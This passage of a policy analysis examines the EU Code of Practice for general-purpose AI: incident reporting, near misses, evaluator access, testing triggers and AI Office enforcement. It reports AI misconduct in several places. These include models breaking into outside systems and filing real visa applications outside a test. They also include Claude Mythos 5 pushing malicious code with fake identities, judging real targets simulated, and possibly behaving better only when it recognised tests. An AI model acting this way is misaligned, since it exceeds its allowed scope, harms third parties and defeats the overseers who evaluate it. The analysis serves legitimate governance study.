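The information must concern the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. A provider that runs products containing the model, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model in those products. The Code lists 11 example methods, which the provider must take into account but need not use. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of known malware and online forums, and privacy-preserving logs of the model's inputs and outputs. The monitoring must still be "appropriate". A provider that relied on user feedback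 alone would have trouble showing that its monitoring was appropriate for cyberattacks, because attackers have no reason to send feedback.

Reading a random sample of conversations is not much better for finding rare misuse. Suppose that 50 conversations a month involve serious hacking and that staff read one conversation in every 10,000. In six months there are 300 such conversations, and the chance that staff see even one of them is

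1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

Software that screens every conversation has a far better chance, although it also raises many false alarms.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search of transcripts can miss an incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August because the scan had left out some transcripts. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incident as severe. Most of these transcripts came from its own tests and training. Privacy makes customers' conversations harder to search, and a provider may not see them at all if the model runs on another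 company's servers.

### Access for independent evaluators

The provider must also let outsiders look. Measure 3.5 requires it to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that the provider has not trained to refuse requests;
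- the written reasoning of both versions, where it is available.

The version with the fewest safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the public version's safeguards. It is also the most dangerous version to share, so the provider may give fewer evaluators access and set stricter security conditions.

The evaluators may publish what they find. The provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, which gives it time to start a new assessment before attackers read about the flaw. The provider may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the model and not using their findings as a threat.

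The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate or how soon after release their access must begin. A provider could probably take a few weeks to select them, but if it took six months, the model might be close to replacement before anyone independent had examined it. The provider doesn't have to give evaluators access for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

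### From a signal to a new Model Report

Suppose that security researchers examine malware from attacks on three small companies and tell a provider that its model seems to have written part of it. The provider would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether its model was involved. If this is reasonably likely and the harm is of a reportable kind, the deadline for an incident report is already running.
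2. It tests whether the model can write such code when someone prompts it as the attackers did. Measure 1.2 requires it to broaden or deepen its assessment based on what it learns.
3. It compares the results with its Model Report. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that they materially undermine its case for accepting the risk, it must carry out a full assessment.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it adds safeguards, restricts access or withdraws the model, and then assesses the risk again.
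5. It updates the Model Report and gives the AI Office access to it.

The provider has to use its judgement throughout, but the comparison with the Model Report matters most. If the provider concludes that any competent programmer could have written the same malware, it can reasonably stop there, and the AI Office receives nothing unless the attacks were serious enough to require an incident report.

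### When a provider must report a serious incident

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report according to the harm:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
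| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code doesn't explain why providers have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. One plausible reason is that a breach may still be spreading, whereas it can take time to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

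The deadlines are in calendar days, and providers may report late only in exceptional circumstances. Each deadline runs from when the provider knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. For the January incident that Anthropic found in August, any deadline would have started seven months after the event. To limit such gaps, Measure 9.1 requires providers to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. They must also tell users and business customers about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

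The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the provider's response. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after that and must include a root cause analysis. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

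For example, a provider that learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious breach must send the initial report by 6 March and updates by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due within 60 days, by 19 July. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin, but delaying resolution means sending more updates.

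All these reports go to authorities. Commitment 9 does not require the provider to tell the victim, although other laws may. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. The Code's deadlines would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia any sooner.

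### Could serious failures escape the reporting duty?

Bastians and Herbosch warn that incidents after the one at Hugging Face may not be reportable, and the Act's definition supports their warning. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's servers, looks around and leaves may cause none of these.

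The Code may not close this gap for signatories. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing meaning, and the Act defines "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that it has to report a breach, and meet the five-day deadline, only if the breach also caused one of the Act's listed harms.

That argument seems weak, since Measure 9.3 names cyberattacks and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves its purpose. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so it doesn't help here.

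Fischer and Presta go further than Bastians and Herbosch. They think the Act's definition arguably would not cover even the Hugging Face attack. The answer may depend largely on whether the private data that OpenAI's agents obtained included personal data. If it did, the attack may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. An otherwise identical attack that exposed no personal data would be harder to fit into the definition.

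Some failures fall outside even the broadest reading. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The incident caused none of the listed harms and involved no breach, but it is important evidence about the risk of losing control because the model left its test and acted on a government website.

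Bastians and Herbosch's warning is therefore sound, and it applies most to companies that have not signed the Code. The five-day rule for breaches does not apply to them, and they could rely on the Act's narrower definition. The dispute over models that a company never releases creates another gap.

### How near misses count

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A provider must report near misses only as part of an incident report, and only if they form a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident, so the AI Office may not learn of them until after someone has suffered harm.

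When a provider identifies a model's risks, it must consider near misses, including those involving similar models from other companies. A near miss can also be grounds for updating a Model Report or reviewing the Framework.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and covering incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, which the EU rules do not require. Setting the threshold for mandatory reports is difficult. The Code's definition of a near miss, if read broadly, could include every request for attack code that a filter only just caught, and a popular model might receive thousands of those a day. A narrower duty could cover cases in which a model took a harmful action in the real world and only luck or an outsider's vigilance prevented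 serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, came across such a case in July 2026.

### What AISI learned about Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

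The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Errors in some of the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. These errors don't fully explain its behaviour, because it also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

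AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, in which the model does not act as intended or respect its limits, had contributed to the incident. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a recreation of the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

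The Code's rules for models in use apply to this case if Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 on the EU market by then, or if Mythos 5 was legally a version of Fable 5, which Anthropic had made generally available. The Code's risk assessment covers versions with few or no safeguards, so the rules can apply even though customers could not buy the configuration AISI tested.

If the rules apply, the case meets several of the Code's triggers. AISI calls it a serious incident, but under the Act it looks like a near miss, because the maintainer refused the code and nobody appears to have been harmed. Anthropic therefore probably did not have to file an incident report with the AI Office. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had then compromised other people's computers, the five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach would very likely have applied.

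The near miss gave Anthropic a possible ground for updating its Model Report, and arguably gave OpenAI the same ground for GPT-5.6 Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues' findings also bear on whether earlier test results were a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. If a developer had dismissed bad behaviour in its tests because the model thought the situation was simulated, it would need to re-examine those results. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway.

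Anthropic's case for accepting the risk may still hold if its safeguards prevent such attacks in the versions customers use. To show this, Anthropic needs evidence that the safeguards stop both an agent acting on its own initiative and a user asking for help with hacking. At the very least, the near miss called for a broader assessment under Measure 1.2.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The lower rate of attacks is good news if training improved the models. But if they only recognised that they were being tested, it is weak evidence of how they would behave in use, and a provider should not rely on it in a Model Report.

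The analyses appeared 11 weeks after AISI's first public report on 4 August. One to three months seems a reasonable time for updating an assessment, and a provider that waited for a full explanation before starting would have used up most of it. The provider should have started as soon as it learned what had happened and added the explanation later.

### The yearly review of the Framework

AISI admitted that its testing rules had fallen behind. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Measure 1.3 requires AI companies to review the Framework regularly, which is meant to prevent the same mistake.

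A signatory must carry out this review every 12 months, counting from when it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence to it. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

- a coming change in how the company develops models that will foreseeably make the risks of at least one of them unacceptable;
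- serious incidents or near misses, involving its own or similar models, that probably indicate an unacceptable risk;
- a material change in a model's risks, for instance because its safeguards have become less effective or its capabilities have grown.

In the review, the company assesses whether the Framework is adequate for how it develops and uses its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It also lists any times it failed to follow the Framework, explains why, and plans a fix if more failures are likely. For example, a company that promised a light test every four weeks but skipped two during a busy training run would have to record this and might need to automate the tests.

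The AI Office gets access to every updated Framework, with a log of the changes. The Code doesn't require the company to send the Office its review, so the Office may have to ask for the list of failures. The Code doesn't specify whether each new model starts another 12-month period. Since the review covers all of a company's models, the sensible reading is that one review a year is enough unless something goes wrong.

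### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures work less well once a developer publishes a model's parameters. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their requests or the model's answers. The developer can still monitor its own products, public forums, malware collections and outside research. These sources may show what the model can do and sometimes how people misuse it, but not how often they do so.

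Evaluators can get access more easily, because the Code allows developers to provide it through a public download. But a developer that publishes only a version with safeguards may still have to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards.

The developer's main difficulty is acting on what it learns. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk. The developer can stop offering the download and change the licence for future users, but it can't delete existing copies or force people to install a safer version. Its monitoring duty also ends once it stops offering the model, even if thousands of copies remain in use.

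The assessment before release therefore has to cover a much longer period. In the earlier hacking example, the total started at 48, including the allowance for weak elicitation. At 1.5 points a month, it reaches the tier at 60 after eight months. If only half the improvement comes from outsiders, it takes 16 months, and people may well keep a downloaded model for longer than that. The developer of a hosted model could add safeguards before then, but a downloadable model would need a larger safety margin from the start, or safeguards that last.

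Lasting safeguards are hard to build into downloadable models because users can fine-tune their copies. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Protein models are specialised tools, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose models, but a developer that relies on filtering should at least test it against fine-tuning before release. The Code also suggests holding back the parameters at first and offering access only through an API. The developer then has some months to monitor the model and can still decide not to release the parameters.

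## What trigger points have providers chosen, and can the AI Office check them?

Each signatory chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in the Framework it gives the AI Office. The public sees a summary at most, because the Code requires publication only as far as it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives two examples of trigger points but no interval for tests during development. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its best models. Its summary does not show what Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI has promised in its own Framework.

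The AI Office can demand the full text and the test records behind it, and since August 2026 it can also test models itself. Establishing whether a company ran a particular test on time is harder, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

### What OpenAI commits itself to

OpenAI's firmest commitment is to run evaluations that are quick to do at scale on each model the document covers before deploying it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a new risk tier. Low scores can help rule the tier out. Because a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, the company also considers other evidence, such as attacks by human testers, experts' opinions and longer external evaluations, before making what it calls a holistic judgement.

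OpenAI's wording on development is looser. It writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and that it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, although the Code doesn't make these evaluations optional. A reader can't work out from this text when the next test is due. The word "may" could be legal caution, and OpenAI does test some unreleased models, since it was testing one when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

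OpenAI's two example triggers are the release of an updated model and a suspected material change in a model's risk. Neither is a date, an amount of computation or a stage of training. An updated model is released after the training that produced it, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the light test has to be finished before customers get the update. During a training run, a suspicion that risk has changed usually comes from testing the model, so the second trigger depends on some other routine of testing, which OpenAI doesn't describe here.

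OpenAI is more careful about what a test result means. It treats the result of a single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolds and prompting methods may later bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A lower bound becomes less informative as outsiders' methods improve, which is a reason to repeat the test. OpenAI uses this limitation to justify safety margins but not to set a date for retesting.

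OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, the fourth of the Code's compulsory risks, and thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than evaluations beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on fake accounts and targeting that a laboratory test would miss. However, the Code requires tiers for all four risks and an assessment of each before release. Without a tier, there is no set level against which to compare the result of a light test for manipulation, and the first useful evidence arrives when people are already using the model.

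### A six-month report or a six-month decision?

The Code requires an updated Model Report every six months, with three exceptions, but OpenAI commits to "determine whether to update" the report for its most capable models. These commitments may be nearly the same, because OpenAI lists three situations in which it will not consider an update necessary, which can be read as a promise to update in all others.

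However, its exceptions are wider than the Code's. Its no-change exception applies unless the model's capabilities have *materially* changed, whereas the Code's applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all.

Suppose that OpenAI's last report gave a model's hacking score as 42, and that post-training then makes the model more willing to act without asking permission but leaves the score unchanged. The Code's no-change exception would no longer apply, because the model's propensities have changed, but the exception in OpenAI's text still would. The two texts would also differ if the score rose to 44 and OpenAI considered the increase immaterial. In both cases the company could skip a report that the Code requires, unless another exception covered the model or the change was serious enough to need its own assessment.

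OpenAI's exception for an upcoming model also differs slightly from the Code's. The Code's exception applies when the provider *will* place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, while OpenAI's applies when it *plans* to release one in that time. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to the postponed report if the release is delayed.

OpenAI's commitments as a signatory remain the same, because a company can't narrow a commitment by paraphrasing it. The full Framework may also follow the Code more closely. But outsiders who want to hold OpenAI to its commitments can see only the looser version.

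For changes between the six-month dates, OpenAI adopts the Code's general test, which is whether something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. OpenAI's examples are further post-training, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. It omits near misses and advances in evaluation methods, which are both on the Code's list. It also doesn't repeat the Code's rule that a provider must finish the assessment before releasing a deliberate change of this kind to customers.

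OpenAI will assess the document as a whole at least once every 12 months and publish material updates, with reasons, within 30 days. Its separate Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to the most severe risks and may go further than the law requires. OpenAI says that only the two documents together describe its practices, so it may test more often than the legal summary suggests.

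### METR's timing section as a model

METR's example Framework, which companies may copy freely, shows how a more specific text could look. In the METR version of November 2025, a hypothetical developer starts to assess risk when pre-training begins and runs light tests at these points:

- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each phase of post-training;
- before giving new teams access to the model;
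- before giving the model new tools or other abilities;
- before using the model to run significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

At each point the developer works out which risk tier the model has reached and adjusts its safeguards and security to match.

METR's list covers four of the six bases that the Code suggests: training compute, development stages, user access and affordances. It adds important internal uses and benchmark results. It has no calendar trigger during development, and a bigger inference budget counts only if one reads it as one of the "other abilities". METR also joins the items with "and/or", which a company's lawyers could take as permission to pick only some of them, so a company that wanted to bind itself to all of them would delete the "or".

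Under these trigger points, the developer in the earlier example of a 100-day training run would do about 13 light tests before the full assessment, plus any triggered by benchmark results. Seven come from testing at each doubling, and six from two phases of post-training, two new teams, one new tool and one significant internal use. This is manageable with automated tests. If OpenAI followed only its two published examples, the same project might include no light tests unless staff had reason to suspect that the risk had changed.

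In its August 2025 version, METR had the developer test at appropriate points "such as" those on the list. In November, METR changed "such as" to "including", which turns the examples into commitments. It also added the six-month full assessment, with the Code's three exceptions, to the timing section.

In the August version, METR also ties safeguards to particular moments. A model reaches one tier when it can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. *Before developing* such a model, the company needs security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. *Before using it internally*, the company must limit and monitor what the model can do to its code and data, and a governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the argument that it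 is safe. *Before releasing it*, the company has to monitor how customers use these abilities. The company can't test a model before developing it, so it has to forecast whether its next training run will reach the tier. Light tests during the run then show whether the forecast was too low.

In the November version, METR writes that it does not consider its example state of the art or believe that the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that the example may not fully comply with the Code. METR also leaves the justification for the trigger points blank, and that is probably the hardest part to write. So the example is evidence that specific triggers are easy to write, but not that any company follows them.

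| | The Code | OpenAI's public summary | METR's example, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Light tests at trigger points the provider chooses | Light tests "from time to time", with two example triggers | Light tests at six kinds of trigger point |
| Before release | Full assessment | Evaluations against preset scores, then an overall judgement | Full assessment |
| After changes | Full assessment if the case for accepting the risks is materially undermined, and before release if the change is deliberate | Assessment and updated report on the same general ground, with no deadline | Full assessment when there are or will be material changes |
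| Regular interval for the best models | Updated report at least every six months, with exceptions | Decision every six months on whether to update, with wider exceptions | Full assessment at least every six months, with the Code's exceptions |
| Internal use | Disputed for models that a company never releases | Covered "in some cases" | Light test before significant internal operations, and a section on internal-use risk reports |
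| What the text leaves open | How many light tests, and how far apart | How often it tests, the preset scores, and when it expects to reach higher tiers | Why these trigger points are the right ones |

### What the AI Office can demand on paper

The AI Office has the full Frameworks, which give it much more information than the public has. If OpenAI's full Framework were as vague as its summary, the Office could object that the company had not described its trigger points at all.

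The AI Office needs records to check whether a company keeps to its Framework. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under the Act and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supply it.

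To check trigger points, the AI Office could most usefully request a list of all the light tests a company ran over some period. The list would give each test's date, the checkpoint tested, the computation used by then, the score and what the company did next. The Office could compare the list with the Framework and see immediately if a test was missing.

A missed test is not necessarily an offence, because the Framework's schedule comes from a voluntary code and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. The Commission would have to argue that the missed test meant the company had failed to assess its risks under Article 55. A false entry in the list would be easier to punish because misleading the Commission is itself an offence, so a company that has skipped a test has good reason to admit it.

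According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, technical compliance dialogues are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. It has held such dialogues since August 2025, so it may know a good deal about some companies' schedules that has never been public.

The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not write to all such developers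 because it had already been in close contact with some. The requests that went to more than 30 companies were about copyright.

Virkkunen's list doesn't include trigger points or the timing of tests during development, but the Commission may still have asked about them. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their Article 55 duties, which include risk assessment. According to the public record, the Commission began with security and with what happens around and after release. Its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents were more closely related to trigger points and test timing, since they also covered changes to the companies' risk assessment.

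If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, Euractiv reports. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. This could be more useful than formal requests for finding missed tests, because an engineer who saw the company cancel a test would know which record the AI Office should request.

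### Testing the model itself

The AI Office may also evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board of member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so when the information a provider has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

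The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and any level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which stops the provider from learning the Commission's tests and preparing its next model for them.

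Few outside evaluators have had access like this. They usually work through an API and can't see inside the model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The institute cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its setup would not reliably detect deliberate underperformance and that it lacked information important for interpreting the results. The Commission's new rules largely remove these limits on access for its own evaluations, but they don't change what companies have to give evaluators they hire themselves.

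An evaluation by the AI Office shows what a model can do at the time of testing, but not what the company knew in March or whether it ran the test it had promised at the second doubling. If the company has kept its old checkpoints, the Office could test those too and compare the scores with the company's records. This would be expensive, but it would be the best available check on a light test.

Finding evaluators is also difficult. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with their developers. The AI Office can draw on its Network of Evaluators, and the Commission invited specialists to apply by 21 June 2026 for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications.

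Another of its events, the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models* with systemic risk, is more relevant to the problem of timing. Embedded evaluators generally work inside a company for the length of a project, with access similar to that of its staff. They could see whether a light test took place without relying on a list drawn up months later. However, the workshop doesn't oblige companies to admit them, and Measure 1.2 doesn't require external evaluators at trigger points.

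Articles 91 and 92 give the AI Office no general power to search a model provider's offices. The Digital Omnibus created inspection powers in 2026, but these apply to AI *systems*, including those a company builds on its own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A chatbot may therefore be open to inspection under rules that don't cover the training of the model behind it.

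### What happens if the AI Office finds a problem

The Commission can order safeguards or a recall, and under the Implementing Regulation it can also act before opening formal proceedings. If there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the rules come to a veto over a release. A missed light test alone would hardly justify such an order, but a missed test followed by signs of a dangerous new capability might.

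The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before imposing a fine. Requests, dialogue and perhaps an evaluation come first, so the company will probably have replaced the model by the time the Commission fines it for a badly timed assessment.

### The complaint about self-declaration

In an open letter to the European Council, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them, according to Uuk. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about, for example, computation use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines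 where necessary.

The complaint is largely correct about trigger points. A company that promises a test at each doubling of effective compute measures the computation, estimates how much its better algorithms should add, decides when a doubling has occurred, runs the test and records the score. The estimate of algorithmic improvement is the least certain step. If the company believes that its algorithms are 1.5 times as efficient as in its previous run, it reaches each trigger with a third less raw computation than if it assumes no improvement. It could therefore delay its tests by making a modest estimate, without falsifying anything.

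The AI Office can check some of this against other evidence. Chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills provide evidence of raw computation, and checkpoints are usually dated. The algorithmic estimate is a matter of judgement, and an outsider would need considerable expertise and access to the company's experiments to challenge it.

It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain, which found that the Office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also co-wrote the open letter, so its criticism is not independent of the letter's. Still, a regulator would need specialists who are in short supply to rerun old checkpoints for several companies.

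### The case for discretion

The companies have a reasonable case for choosing their own trigger points. OpenAI says its methods are evolving and its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. It also says its Preparedness Framework has the advantage of not depending on the compute thresholds in particular laws. A regulator that had fixed a schedule in 2025 would have had to guess which changes would matter a year later. Companies may also come to treat a legal minimum as all they need to do.

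There is also a case for keeping some details confidential. Publishing a company's exact tests and the scores that trigger a closer look would give competitors information about its training, and the tests could end up in training data and lose their value.

These arguments support letting a company decide which tests to run and when, but they are much weaker reasons for not disclosing afterwards that the tests took place. A competitor would learn little from a dated list of light tests without the questions or scores, but the AI Office and the public could see from it whether "from time to time" had meant every two weeks or once a year.

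## How much can a model's capabilities change between assessments?

A model's capabilities can change a great deal between assessments. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has grown roughly two- to fourfold every six months since 2024. New tools and settings can also make a model that is already on sale more capable without further training. Most of the growth in capabilities has followed fairly steady trends, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Some apparent growth comes from better tests, which can reveal abilities that a model already had.

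### Do capabilities appear suddenly during training?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, including multi-digit arithmetic, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved steeply. A developer extrapolating from its smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

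Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steepness often came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. With measures that gave partial credit, the jumps the paper examined largely became gradual improvement.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model has to get every step right, and it succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability p²⁰:

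| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Although the model's skill at each step improves smoothly, the model goes from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it. An attacker often gains nothing from a break-in that fails at step 17, so the success rate for the whole task is a closer measure of the danger, but the success rate at each step is a better early warning. A developer that records only completed attacks could see 1 per cent at one test and 36 per cent at the next, and think that the model's skill had jumped in between.

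Developers track pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Loss can help forecast a model's strength after pre-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

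That later stage can matter a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures, in which the capability index combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
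| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |

OpenAI's o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. By comparison, Anthropic took about eight months to gain 10 points between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the advantage of o1 and o3 comes from using more inference compute to reason at length before they answer, which reinforcement learning makes productive.

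These gains were large, but they don't seem to have come all at once. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes earlier, reasonable arguments that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, with models able to do eight-hour programming tasks by August. Developers did scale it up, but progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

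That evidence comes from finished models, so it can't rule out a sudden improvement in the middle of a training run. Public measurements from inside a run are scarce, but *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, collects test results for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The April version was much stronger, by roughly four months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch doesn't date the early checkpoint, so the speed of the improvement is unknown. But people who relied on the early results underrated the model that Anthropic supplied.

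### How much stronger is the next model?

The best-known measure of capability growth between models is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent is likely to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than the agent.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and times them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

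P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h the agent's time horizon, and b a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon grows fourfold, the success rate on a task as long as the old horizon rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

METR's original estimate, published in March 2025, was that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 came out at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. For a doubling time of d days, growth over six months is 2^(182/d):

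| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, ryan_greenblatt | 210 days | 1.8-fold |
| 2024, ryan_greenblatt | 185 days | 2.0-fold |
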